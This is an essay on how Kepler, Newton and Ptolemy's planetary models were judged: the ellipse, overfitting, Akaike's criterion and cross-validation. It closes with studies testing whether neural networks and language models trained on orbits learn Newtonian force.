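Kepler called the rejected model the vicarious, or substitute, hypothesis, and he kept using it to calculate Mars's direction from the Sun. He also wrote a chapter on how it could be so accurate, a question that Gattei (2009) quotes as a title, *Why, and to What Extent, May a False Hypothesis Yield the Truth?* He answered that the longitudes depend mainly on the distance from the Sun to the equant, which the model had nearly right, and much less on where the centre lies between them. So a false hypothesis can give true results, but only for quantities that its false parts barely affect.

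Kepler had already discussed the general point in about 1600, in a defence of Tycho against Nicolaus Ursus, who held that astronomical hypotheses were only devices for calculation. Kepler replied that two hypotheses might agree in their geometry, but "each hypothesis will have its own peculiar corollary in the physical realm". A false hypothesis could therefore not give true results in every respect. This argument works better against Osiander than against Tycho, whose system gave the same distances as Copernicus's.

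### A force from the Sun

Kepler next worked out how the Earth moves. Astronomers had always modelled the Sun, or the Earth, as moving uniformly around the centre of its circle. That conflicted with Kepler's belief that a planet moves faster when it is closer to the Sun.

Kepler used sightings of Mars taken 687 days apart, the length of its year, to locate the Earth at several points on its orbit. These points put the centre of the orbit roughly halfway between the Sun and the point of uniform motion. His values for the eccentricity ranged from 0.0153 to 0.025. Rather than average them, he adopted 0.018, exactly half of Tycho's figure, as his physics required. The true value was about 0.017.

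*Astronomia nova* presents Kepler's study of the Earth's orbit after the failure of the vicarious hypothesis. According to Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 25* (2026), the book almost reverses the real order, and Kepler's idea of a solar force had pushed him to make that study.

Kepler thought that the Sun rotates and sends out an influence like magnetism, which sweeps the planets around and weakens with distance. A planet's speed should then be inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun. This holds exactly at the nearest and farthest points of an orbit, and he extended it to the rest. The rule fails when different planets are compared. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth, but the Earth moves only 2.3 times as fast.

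By this rule, the time a planet spends on a short piece of its orbit is proportional to its distance from the Sun. To find the time for a longer stretch, Kepler divided half the orbit into 180 pieces and added up the distances. This was so laborious that he replaced the sum with the area swept out by the line from the Sun to the planet. The result is the area law, by which the line sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

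Kepler knew that the area law did not exactly match the rule it replaced, and he treated it as a convenient approximation. For the Earth, it agreed with Tycho's theory to within 34 arcseconds. In fact the area law is exact for a planet that only the Sun pulls on, while the rule it approximated is wrong except at the planet's nearest and farthest points from the Sun. Like the vicarious model, this is a case of a false hypothesis giving true results, though a stranger one.

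### From the circle to the ellipse

The area law, applied to a circular orbit for Mars, again gave errors of about 8 arcminutes. In this model, Mars moved too fast near the two ends of its orbit and too slowly along the sides. Narrowing the orbit at the sides would reduce the area there, and so the time Mars spends there. Triangulation also showed that the orbit was narrower than a circle at the sides, but it was too imprecise to show by how much.

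Kepler wanted a shape that a physical cause could produce, so he didn't simply try an ellipse. He imagined Mars moving steadily on a small epicycle while the Sun's force carried it around, which gave an egg-shaped orbit. To calculate areas, he approximated the egg with an ellipse 858 parts in 100,000 narrower than the circle on each side. The errors were again about 8 arcminutes, but in the opposite direction.

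The true orbit therefore had to lie about halfway, 429 parts inside the circle. According to the translation in *Kepler's Differential Equations* (2011), Kepler then noticed, "perhaps by chance", the secant of 5°18′, which is 1.00429. This angle is the largest that the Sun and the centre of the orbit can make as seen from Mars. It meant that Mars on the circle would be 1.00429 radii from the Sun at the side of the orbit, when it ought to be exactly 1 radius away. He generalised this into a rule for every point:

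distance from the Sun = *a*(1 + *e* cos *E*),

where *a* is the radius of the circle and *E* is the angle around its centre, starting from aphelion.

This is the distance in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, but Kepler did not see that at first. He marked off the distances along the wrong lines and got an orbit that he called "puffy-cheeked", then rejected it because its longitudes seemed wrong. The Tufts University notes accept this reason. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008) says instead that the curve fits Tycho's observations and that Kepler made a mistake in his calculation. Longitudes calculated from the area inside the curve support the dictionary's account, since they differ from the ellipse's by at most about an arcminute, which is too little to detect in Tycho's data.

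Kepler returned to the ellipse and found that his own distance rule already produced it. "O ridiculous me!" he wrote. He explained the changing distance by supposing that the Sun attracted one magnetic pole of Mars and repelled the other.

The table compares the orbits he tried. The errors in longitude are as seen from the Sun.

| Orbit | Rule for speed | Largest error in longitude | Distance from the Sun |
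|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, centre fitted freely | Equant | 2′ | 2% too great at aphelion, 2% too small at the near end |
| Circle, centre at the midpoint | Equant | 8′ | Right at the ends, 0.4% too great at the sides |
| Circle | Equal areas | 8′ | Right at the ends, 0.4% too great at the sides |
| Narrow oval | Equal areas | 8′, the other way | Right at the ends, 0.4% too small at the sides |
| Ellipse | Equal areas | About 2′ | Right throughout |

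The ellipse gives these longitudes with three fitted numbers (the eccentricity and the direction and date of aphelion), while the vicarious hypothesis needed four. Kepler also checked the ellipse against 28 of Tycho's observations as seen from the Earth, where errors can be larger. The average error was under 3 arcminutes and the largest was under 6. According to the Tufts University notes, bad observations caused most of the error in three of the four worst cases.

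According to the notes, this was more than a twentyfold improvement on all earlier accounts. That is true of the published tables, but it exaggerates the ellipse's contribution, because Tycho and Longomontanus had already corrected the apogee, to which Carman attributes most of the error.

*From the epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's ellipse* quotes Newton's later remark that Kepler knew the orbit to be "not circular but oval" and had guessed that it was an ellipse. This is partly fair, because triangulation showed only that the orbit was some kind of oval. The ellipse followed if the area law was true, but the best evidence for the area law was that it led to the ellipse. Still, the two together predicted well, and they agreed with Kepler's distance rule, which he could check without assuming either.

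### What Kepler's laws explained

Kepler published the ellipse and the area law in 1609, though he stated the area law clearly only in 1621. In 1619 he added a third law, that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Mars is on average 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 1.881 years to complete an orbit, and both 1.524³ and 1.881² are about 3.54.

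In Patel's interview, Tao points out that Kepler fitted the third law to only six planets and was lucky that it was right. The later astronomer Johann Bode popularised a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun. Uranus and the asteroid Ceres fitted it when astronomers discovered them, but Neptune did not, and Tao considers the pattern a fluke.

Tao also says that Kepler had no explanation for his laws. Kepler thought he had one, and the full title of *Astronomia nova* describes an astronomy based on causes. He proposed a magnetic force, a physical cause of the kind that critics say Ptolemy lacked, but it was the wrong cause because a planet needs no push along its path.

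The laws did much better at unifying planetary motion. One shape and one rule for speed applied to every planet, including the Earth, which removed the need for the equant, Copernicus's small epicycles and the rocking planes. But the three laws were independent of one another, since an ellipse doesn't require equal areas and neither implies the third law. They also didn't explain why the Moon's motion is so irregular or why a stone falls.

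### Newton

Newton's law of gravitation, which researchers now use to test what neural networks have learned from orbits, supplied the connection. Every two bodies attract each other with a force

*F* = *G m M* / *r*²,

where *m* and *M* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

The area law follows from the direction of the force alone. With no force on it, a planet would move in a straight line at constant speed, and its line to the Sun would sweep out triangles of equal area in equal times. A pull towards the Sun shifts the planet parallel to that line, which leaves the area of the triangle unchanged.

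The ellipse with the Sun at one focus depends on the force weakening with the square of the distance. So does the third law, which is easiest to derive for a circular orbit. A planet with period *T* moves at speed 2π*r*/*T*, and staying on the circle takes an acceleration of 4π²*r*/*T*². Setting this equal to the Sun's pull, *GM*/*r*², gives

*T*² = 4π²*r*³ / *GM*.

The mass of the planet does not appear, which is why one rule fits them all.

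Newton's theory also implies that Kepler's laws are slightly wrong. The planets attract one another, so their orbits are not perfect ellipses. They also pull on the Sun, so the exact form of the third law contains the sum of the Sun's and the planet's masses. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, which makes the third law wrong by about 0.1 per cent for Jupiter. *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025) notes that Tycho's data were precise enough to show that Mars's orbit was not a circle, but too coarse to show the effects of other planets' pulls, which would have led Kepler astray.

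The same law covers things that no planetary model had addressed, such as the fall of a stone. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so the Earth's pull on it should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker than at the ground. A stone falls 4.9 metres in its first second. The distance fallen grows with the square of the time, so under a force 3,600 times weaker the same fall should take 60 seconds. The Moon's orbit does bend away from a straight line by 4.9 metres in 60 seconds.

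The Moon also pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, and this difference raises the tides. The Sun disturbs the Moon's orbit in the same way, which causes the evection that Ptolemy modeled with his crank mechanism.

Leibniz, Newton's contemporary, objected that Newton's theory of gravity let bodies act on each other across empty space with no mechanism to connect them. Newton had explained less about the physical cause of the motion than Kepler had tried to.

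## When a good fit counts in a model's favour

Enough circles can reproduce any path, so critics of epicycles argue that matching a planet's path proves nothing. This argument counts against Ptolemy only if he was free to add as many circles as he liked.

### Enough circles fit any path

Mathematicians write a point in a plane as a complex number, *z* = *x* + *iy*, where *x* and *y* are its coordinates and *i* is the square root of −1. In this notation *a* exp(*iwt*) is a point moving steadily around a circle. The size of *a* gives the radius, *w* the speed of turning and *t* the time. An epicycle adds a second term, and each further epicycle adds another:

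*z*(*t*) = *a*₁ exp(*iw*₁*t*) + *a*₂ exp(*iw*₂*t*) + …

Hanson (1960), in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy*, proved that a sum of finitely many circular motions can follow any continuous closed path of finite length, keeping the planet within any chosen distance of the path at every moment, however small that distance. With suitable speeds, the sum can also follow many paths that never exactly repeat.

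His most surprising example is a square. If a planet goes round a square at a steady speed, the main circle and the first three epicycles have radii in the proportions 1, 1/9, 1/25 and 1/49. In each circuit they turn once forward, three times backward, five times forward and seven times backward. The main circle alone misses the corners by 19 per cent of their distance from the centre, two circles by 10 per cent, and ten circles by 2 per cent.

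Hanson meant this as a defence of Ptolemy. Some historians had implied that ancient astronomy failed because its mathematics was weak, and he replied that Ptolemy could have described a square orbit "had the heavens required it".

Mathematicians know such sums as Fourier series, and some people say Ptolemy was doing an early form of Fourier analysis. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 1* (2024) calls this "Good math, bad history". The circles in a Fourier series turn at whole multiples of one basic speed, and a formula gives the size of each. Ptolemy found his circles one at a time, and he used an equant, which produces motion that no finite set of steadily turning circles can reproduce exactly. He could not have known the theorem, which came long after him.

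### What could have refuted Ptolemy

No observation could refute a theory that said only that each planet moves on some combination of circles. If every combination tried so far had failed, a defender could say that the right one had not been found yet, and the theorem guarantees that one exists. Carman (2010), in *La refutabilidad del sistema de epiciclos y deferentes de Ptolomeo*, illustrates this with an orbit shaped like Homer Simpson's face, drawn with 10,000 epicycles.

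Carman then adds Ptolemy's own requirements to see when the theory starts to forbid something.

- Ptolemy required the deferent to turn at the planet's average speed and the epicycle to turn once per loop. This forbids nothing if he may add more circles. Subtract the two required circles from the planet's path, and what remains is another path that further circles can reproduce.
- He also tied the planets to the Sun. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the trips around the ecliptic and the loops must add up to the number of years, and the loops must fall at opposition. These rules do forbid something. A planet with Mars's average speed that looped twice as often would break them, and extra circles couldn't help, because both numbers come straight from observation.
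- The nested shells required Venus's greatest distance to match the Sun's least distance, which Ptolemy had found separately.

The rules about the Sun could have failed, but they hold for any planet that circles the Sun outside the Earth's orbit. Carman concludes that observations could have refuted Ptolemy's mathematics only where it reflected the Sun-centred arrangement, which is why they never did. The shells were Ptolemy's own claim, and Carman is impressed by how close they came to passing. With the revised figures for Mercury in the *Planetary Hypotheses*, he puts Venus's greatest distance at 1,146 Earth radii, about 1 per cent short of the Sun's 1,160. But Ptolemy's figure for the Sun was so sensitive to small errors that such a close match involved a good deal of luck.

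Carman's first result assumes that Ptolemy would have added circles whenever he needed them. In practice he stopped at one epicycle for Mars. Once the Sun's motion is known, his model for the longitude of Mars has five parameters:

- the speed of the epicycle's centre, C;
- its position on some starting date;
- the size of the epicycle;
- the size of the eccentricity;
- the direction of the apogee.

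Once these are set, any observation of Mars can show the model to be wrong.

### Overfitting

A model with a fixed number of parameters can still have too many. In *Simplicity in Model Selection*, the philosopher John Norton gives the example of a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three successive days. One hypothesis is that it comes within a few minutes of 12:00. Another is that these three times repeat in a three-day cycle, which fits the data perfectly.

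If the differences between days are due to chance, the cycle will predict worse than the average of the three old times. It fits those times perfectly only because it copies chance delays that will not happen again. Suppose the bus's arrival times vary randomly by about 3 minutes around a fixed time. The cycle predicts each new day from one old day, so its error combines the chance variation of both days and is typically 4.2 minutes. The average's error is typically 3.5 minutes, because some of the chance variation in the old times cancels out.

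This is overfitting, and it makes a model's fit to existing data unreliable evidence for the model. Adding a parameter improves that fit or leaves it unchanged, whether or not the parameter corresponds to anything real.

### Akaike's criterion

The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much of a model's fit to discount. His criterion starts from the likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the data actually observed. Find the parameter values that make this probability as high as possible, take its natural logarithm, and subtract the number of parameters:

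score = best log-likelihood − number of parameters.

The model with the highest score should predict new data from the same source best.

The penalty is one unit per parameter because chance errors in the data pull each fitted parameter slightly away from its best value. On average, this raises the log-likelihood of those data by half a unit and lowers that of an equal amount of new data by half a unit. The log-likelihood of the original data is therefore one unit too high per parameter as an estimate for new data.

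Suppose one model has a log-likelihood of −100 with 6 parameters and another has −98 with 10. The second fits better, but subtracting the number of parameters gives scores of −106 and −108, so the criterion favours the first. The second model's four extra parameters needed to raise the log-likelihood by more than four, and they raised it by only two. If the second model had reached −95, it would have scored −105 and won. *Kepler versus Akaike* (Stachowiak, 2008) uses the Earth's orbit to make this point against the view that the criterion always favours the simpler model.

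The rule is easy to apply to astronomy if the errors of observation are random, independent and of a known typical size *s*. Each observation that a model misses by *d* then lowers its log-likelihood by *d*²/(2*s*²). If observations are accurate to 10 arcminutes, as in Ptolemy's time, missing one position of Mars by 4 degrees lowers the log-likelihood by 288. An eccentric without an equant makes errors of that size at the ends of Mars's loops. The equant removes these errors without adding a parameter, so the rule does not penalise it.

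Kepler's 8-arcminute discrepancy shows that how much a better fit counts depends on the precision of the data. If observations are good to 10 arcminutes, a miss of 8 lowers the log-likelihood by only a third of a unit, and removing one such miss wouldn't justify a new parameter. If we take Tycho's observations as good to 2 arcminutes, the same miss lowers it by 8 units.

### Counting parameters in astronomy

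Forster and Sober (1994) brought Akaike's result into philosophy in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*. Scientists often follow Ockham's razor and prefer simpler theories, but it is hard to say why a simpler theory should be more likely to be right. Forster and Sober answered that the data can favour a simpler theory, because a theory with fewer parameters loses less of its fit when new data arrive. They extended the idea to theories that unify separate facts, and to the choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy.

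The case for Copernicus is that his scheme needs fewer free parameters. An Earth-centred scheme that leaves every circle free needs a speed and a starting position for each of five circles: the epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, and the deferents of Venus and Mercury. Copernicus gets all ten parameters from the Earth's own motion. If the two schemes fit equally well, Akaike's criterion favours his by ten units.

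But Ptolemy's rules tie those circles to the mean Sun, so his models have no more parameters for longitude than a Sun-centred version of the same geometry. Counting parameters doesn't show whether a theory implies a connection or its author added it as a separate rule.

Forster and Sober saw a more general form of this difficulty, which they called the sub-family problem. Someone could pick the best-fitting curve from a complicated family and treat it as a separate theory, which then has no adjustable parameters and receives no penalty. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, a later article, describes their solution, which is that Akaike's framework itself rules out this ad hoc use of the criterion. Roughly, Akaike's score is right on average for a family chosen in advance, but someone who picks a curve because it fits has already used the data, whatever the parameter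 count.

Kepler's case against Copernicus is clearer. Forster (2006), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success*, notes that adding an epicycle to a Copernican model can never make its best fit worse, since the new circle's radius could be zero. Because enough circles can follow any orbit, some Copernican model must fit the data better than Kepler's laws. Forster therefore needs a way to separate earned fit from what he calls "fudged" fit, and he finds it plausible that Akaike's penalty would put Kepler ahead.

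Few extra circles are needed. Seen from the Sun, Kepler's ellipse for Mars is a sum of circles. If half its long axis is 60 units, the main circle has its centre 8.4 units from the Sun and carries an epicycle with a radius of 2.8 units. Both values are close to those in Copernicus's model. The next two epicycles have radii of only 0.20 and 0.07 units, and with them the sum follows the ellipse to within about an arcminute. *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985) also concluded that one or two extra epicycles could have matched the accuracy of Tycho's observations.

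An astronomer who added those two epicycles would have had to set a size and a starting position for each, whereas Kepler's eccentricity fixes all the sizes at once. If the two models fit equally well, the ellipse is four units ahead, a real but not overwhelming advantage. Epicycles could have predicted Mars about as well as Kepler did, so the best reasons for preferring Kepler have to come from more than longitudes.

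### Where the criterion runs out

Forster reports the philosopher Kieseppä's objection that nobody has proved that the conditions of Akaike's theorem hold for Copernican models. The theorem also doesn't cover models with more parameters than data points, although large neural networks of this kind often predict well. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2006) add in *Bayes Not Bust* that Akaike's criterion can be inconsistent, meaning it may keep choosing the wrong model however much data there is. In standard cases it keeps a single useless parameter about 16 per cent of the time, and more data does not lower that figure.

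Forster's own remedy is cross-validation: leave out one observation, fit the model to the others, check its prediction of the missing one, and repeat for each observation in turn. The average of the three bus times has a typical error of 2.5 minutes. If we predict each day from the other two, the typical error is 3.7 minutes, a more realistic figure. The three-day cycle fails completely, because it makes no prediction for a day that is left out. Cross-validation requires no theory of simplicity and no count of parameters.

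Spanos (2006), in *The Curve-Fitting Problem, Akaike-type Model Selection, and the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that ranking models is the wrong aim, since the best model in a bad set may still have systematic errors. He would instead check a model's errors for a pattern. Kepler did something similar when he used the pattern of errors from a circular orbit to work out how to change the orbit's shape.

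Spanos tests the ellipse on 28 of Kepler's distances for Mars and finds no pattern in the errors. But the distances fit the ellipse to about 2 parts in 100,000, while an error of one arcminute in a direction corresponds to 29 parts in 100,000. Distances that fit this closely probably came at least partly from Kepler's own theory, so they are a poor test of it.

Norton calls the whole step from statistics to the history of astronomy "an overreach". Akaike's criterion is for finding a true relation hidden by random noise, and it assumes that the truth lies somewhere within the model under test. Noise was not the issue between Copernicus and Ptolemy, because with the same numbers their theories give the same longitudes, so more accurate observations of longitude could not have favoured either one.

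I think Norton is right about this, and his objection also applies to *Bayes in the sky* (2008), a review of statistics in cosmology. It says that a Bayesian comparison, which penalises parameters that aren't needed to fit the data, would prefer Newton's theory to the "baroque construction of epicycles". But all five of Ptolemy's parameters for Mars are needed to fit the data. Newton's theory needs four, because the third law ties the size of an orbit to its period. Having one fewer parameter per planet is a small part of the case for Newton's theory, which also fits better and covers falling stones and the tides.

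### Measurements that agree

Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, argue that good evidence requires more than accurate prediction. Akaike's criterion estimates how well a model would do if someone repeated the same observations, but not how well it would do on observations of a different kind.

Their example is Kepler's third law. In its place, they fit a curve with five adjustable coefficients to the periods and distances of the six planets Kepler knew. Fitted to their figures, the curve matches every period to within about half a day, while the third law is off by about 42 days for Saturn. More measurements of the same six planets would therefore favour the curve. But at the distance of Uranus, which nobody had yet discovered, the curve predicts a period of about 170 years, whereas the real period is 84 years.

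Myrvold and Harper think Newton had a good reason to trust the law beyond the six planets. Given his laws of motion, each planet's period and distance measure the strength of the Sun's pull. If the pull weakens with the square of the distance, every planet should imply the same pull at any chosen place. At seven times the Earth's distance from the Sun, the six results are:

| Planet | Implied acceleration towards the Sun |
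|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.8060 |
| Venus | 0.8055 |
| Earth | 0.8057 |
| Mars | 0.8060 |
| Jupiter | 0.8069 |
| Saturn | 0.8120 |

The unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun per year, per year. All six agree to within 1 per cent, although Mercury is much closer to the Sun than Saturn is.

Newton had a second way to measure how the pull weakens with distance, using one planet at a time. If the power of the distance were not exactly −2, the long axis of the planet's orbit would slowly turn. A turn of one degree per orbit would imply a power of −2.0055. The planets' axes hardly turn, so each orbit separately supports the same law as the comparison between planets. No second method could check the coefficients of the fitted curve, because they describe only that curve.

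By this standard, Ptolemy had some good evidence that he couldn't use. The epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn each give the direction of the mean Sun, and all three agree, but his theory had no common cause for them to measure. In Copernicus's theory, all three measure the Earth's motion.

### What makes a change ad hoc

Forster and Sober's approach suggests that a change is ad hoc if it adds parameters without improving the fit enough to justify them. That describes one common fault, but Ptolemy's lunar crank would pass this test. The crank added one parameter and removed errors of up to 2°39′ at half Moon. With observations good to 10 arcminutes, a single half Moon would improve the fit by more than a hundred times the amount needed to justify the parameter. The crank's real fault is that it gives the half Moon the wrong width, which would not show up in any score based on longitudes.

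The definition used earlier for the crank is better. Under it, a change is ad hoc if it has no other testable consequence. Such a change protects the theory without exposing it to any new test.

Whether a change is ad hoc can also depend on the rest of the theory. If the circles are only lines in a diagram, an extra circle added only to adjust longitudes is ad hoc because it has no other consequences. If the circles are solid shells with no gaps between them, the same addition changes the distance of every body farther out, and one of those distances may be measurable.

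### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers say a theory accommodates known facts when the theorist used them to build it. They disagree about whether these facts support the theory less than facts it predicts. *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* (Syrjänen, 2022) lists William Whewell and Charles Peirce among those who thought prediction counts for more, and John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who did not.

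The argument for giving successful predictions extra weight is that a clever person can make a theory fit known facts, so the fit may reflect the person's skill. The argument against is that when people learned a fact has no bearing on whether the theory is true. Observers at the eclipse of 1919 confirmed Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight. If astronomers had measured the bending a century earlier, it would be odd to believe the theory any less.

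Overfitting explains part of the disagreement. Forster describes a proposal by Christopher Hitchcock and Sober to treat accommodation as the part of a fit that comes from adjusting parameters. Once Akaike's penalty subtracts that part, the order of events no longer matters. Kepler, for example, could have fitted his equant model of Mars to a different four of his twelve oppositions and still had eight left to test it on.

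But the penalty covers only the parameters in the finished model. An astronomer may have tried and discarded several arrangements first, as Swerdlow thinks Ptolemy did before he settled on the equant, and that process also adjusted the theory to the data. Readers rarely learn how many attempts there were. Nobody can tune a theory to observations that don't yet exist, so hidden adjustment can't explain its success with later ones.

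Syrjänen accepts that such advantages exist but thinks they are modest and arise only in certain circumstances. More accommodated data can outweigh a few predictions. He also argues that when many theorists compete over a long period, some will make successful predictions by luck. That seems a fair warning about single successes, though it applies less when one theory repeatedly predicts precise numbers correctly.

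He prefers the philosopher John Worrall's approach, which asks whether a fact follows from the theory or whether the theorist put it in "by hand". This test is easier to apply to Ptolemy than one based on dates. For instance, it matters less whether Ptolemy had the brightening of Mars in mind when he built his model, which Carman and Díez and Gardner dispute, because the amount of brightening follows from proportions that he set without using it.

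The same test goes against Ptolemy on the position of the loops, which he put at opposition by hand and Copernicus could derive.

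## Neural networks trained to predict orbits

Ptolemy's models are hard to judge by quantities he didn't fit, because few ancient measurements survive and nobody knows exactly how he arrived at the models. Researchers can design such a test for a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights. They train the network to predict the positions of simulated planets, then check its answers about something else, such as force.

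### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer predicts the next item, or token, in a sequence by combining information from all the earlier ones. The tokens here were planetary coordinates instead of the pieces of words used in language models.

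Each training sequence described one simulated system, with a star between half and five times as massive as the Sun and up to ten planets. It gave 1,000 positions, spaced either a week or six months apart. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 equal bins, so the model predicted a position by choosing a bin for each coordinate. The 10 million sequences contained 20 billion tokens, about 180 for each of the model's weights.

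On systems outside the training data, the network's R² was above 0.9999. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average position. A planet usually moves only a little from one position to the next, so a high score is fairly easy to reach. Based on the paper's error figures, repeating the last position would score about 0.998. The network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's one step ahead, and roughly 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

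A false model can also have an R² above 0.9999. The circle with a midpoint equant that Kepler rejected for Mars has a calculated R² of about 0.99999.

Vafa and colleagues calculated the orbits from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time, and left out the planets' pull on one another. A network could therefore predict these data perfectly by working out the right ellipses and the planets' speeds along them, without representing force.

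### The inductive bias probe

A small set of examples never settles how to treat new cases, as Norton's bus times showed. A learning system's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt anyway. Vafa and colleagues use this tendency to test for a world model, a learned representation of the states and rules that generate the data. Their test, the inductive bias probe, works like this for orbits:

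1. Decide what counts as the state of the system. Vafa and colleagues took the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which in Newton's mechanics determine everything that happens next.
2. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, and calculate it for one point on each of 100 orbits.
3. Retrain a copy of the network on those 100 values, so that it outputs the invented quantity instead of the next position.
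4. Repeat this with 100 invented quantities, and run all 100 retrained copies on the same new orbits.
5. Compare the outputs for pairs of points. If the network relies on the state, two points with nearly the same state should get nearly the same output from every copy. Points with very different states should usually get different outputs.
6. Do the same with a comparison model that receives the true state, and see how closely the two patterns agree.

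The probe tests for the pattern that any rule based on the state would produce. It does not score individual answers as right or wrong, because many rules could fit 100 values.

The orbit network did poorly. It gave similar outputs for points with very different states, and different outputs for points with very similar states.

In a social media thread, Vafa (2025) explained the reason for testing models on new tasks. He wrote that Newton added little to Kepler for orbits alone, but that Newton's laws also explain pendulums, cannonballs and rockets. This reasoning is close to the standard of independent success applied earlier to Ptolemy.

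Networks trained to predict orbits may keep only the information they need to predict the next position. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello, although they did not show it for orbits. They trained several networks on the moves of millions of games, and the next move the networks rated most likely was legal more than 99 per cent of the time. When retrained to output the whole board, a network often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. It had kept enough information to choose a legal move but not enough to reconstruct the position.

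### The force test

Vafa and colleagues also retrained the network to output gravitational force. They started with the eight planets of our solar system and gave it the correct size and direction of the force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor.

This is the clearest of their results because the task was so simple. They scaled the arrows so that the longest on each orbit had length 1, which cancels the masses. The correct arrow then points at the Sun, and its length is the square of the ratio of the planet's least distance from the Sun to its current distance.

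They then retrained the network to predict only the size of the force, using about 10,000 systems with one planet each. They used symbolic regression, a computer search through possible formulas, to find the formula that best fit the network's predictions for new points. They did this for five random samples of points.

| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
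| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. Three of the five formulas do not contain *r*.

The comparison model estimated the force at each point by averaging the known forces at the two points with the most similar true states. The same search recovered Newton's law from these estimates in all five samples, so the search could find the law when the estimates followed it.

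Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which goes further than the evidence. All five samples came from the answers of a single retrained network, so the formulas differ because the search found different poor fits to the same answers. The safer conclusion is that no simple formula in the masses and the distance describes what the network does.

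The test may also have been unfair, because the comparison model received the planets' masses directly. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so no network could work out that mass, or the size of the force, from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by supplying two correct force values for every system tested, so the network only had to find how the force changes with distance.

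They also trained a new network on 10 million pairs of bodies of similar mass, so both bodies moved noticeably and their paths revealed both masses. The probe again gave a poor result, and this time the formula was *m*₁/exp(*r*). This correctly grows with one of the masses and shrinks with distance, but it shrinks far too quickly at large distances.

### Language models on the same problem

The orbit network was not trained on any text about physics, but general language models have been trained on many descriptions of Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues tested three: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one 450 positions of a planet around a star, with the size of the force at 10 of them, and asked for the missing values. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the Sun but not that the values were forces. They repeated this for five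 systems.

Most of the answers were poor, and the formulas fitted to them did not match Newton's law. The task was not hard for anyone who thought of gravity. Multiplying two of the values in the sample prompt by the square of the planet's distance gives 0.02118 and 0.02119. Dividing this nearly constant product by the square of any other distance gives the missing value there.

The three models failed differently from the orbit network, because they had the law available but did not apply it to unlabelled numbers. The test was also small, and developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones. Vafa says in MIT's article about the research, *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

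### Bins and long histories

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the failure to two choices Vafa and colleagues had made about the network's input, the use of bins and the long history of positions.

The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which start out random. Neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the range, and the network has to learn which ones are close together. Liu and colleagues tested how well the network released by Vafa and colleagues had learned this. They used a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that matches a known quantity. The best match to the real coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit drawn from the probe's values breaks up into four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that represents coordinates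 this poorly cannot work out distances, and so cannot work out forces.

This probably isn't the main cause. The probe examined only the lists the network starts its calculation with, and Liu and colleagues concede that the network could hold a better map in a form that no weighted sum would reveal. It must recover precise positions at some stage, or it couldn't predict the next position so well.

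Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on plain coordinates, without bins. Small errors in these networks' predictions built up quickly, and the predicted planet sometimes fell into the Sun, so they added random errors to the training inputs to make the networks more robust. With the right amount of added error, these networks predicted better than networks using bins. But this change alone did not produce an accurate internal value for the force.

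The results depended on the context length, the number of past positions given to the network. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and for the ellipse's dimensions, such as its length and width.

| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the ellipse's measurements | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
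| Error in predicted positions | larger | smaller |

The paper describes the network with the short context as Newtonian and the one with the long context as Keplerian. The change from one to the other was gradual as the context got longer.

A simple calculation shows why a short context favours force. Suppose a planet is now at *r* and was at *r*′ one time step earlier. With no force acting, it would next be at 2*r* − *r*′. Gravity shifts it from that point by roughly the acceleration times the square of the time step. A network that receives only *r* and *r*′ must calculate this shift to predict accurately, so a quantity close to the force has to appear somewhere inside it. This makes it less surprising that the probe found one.

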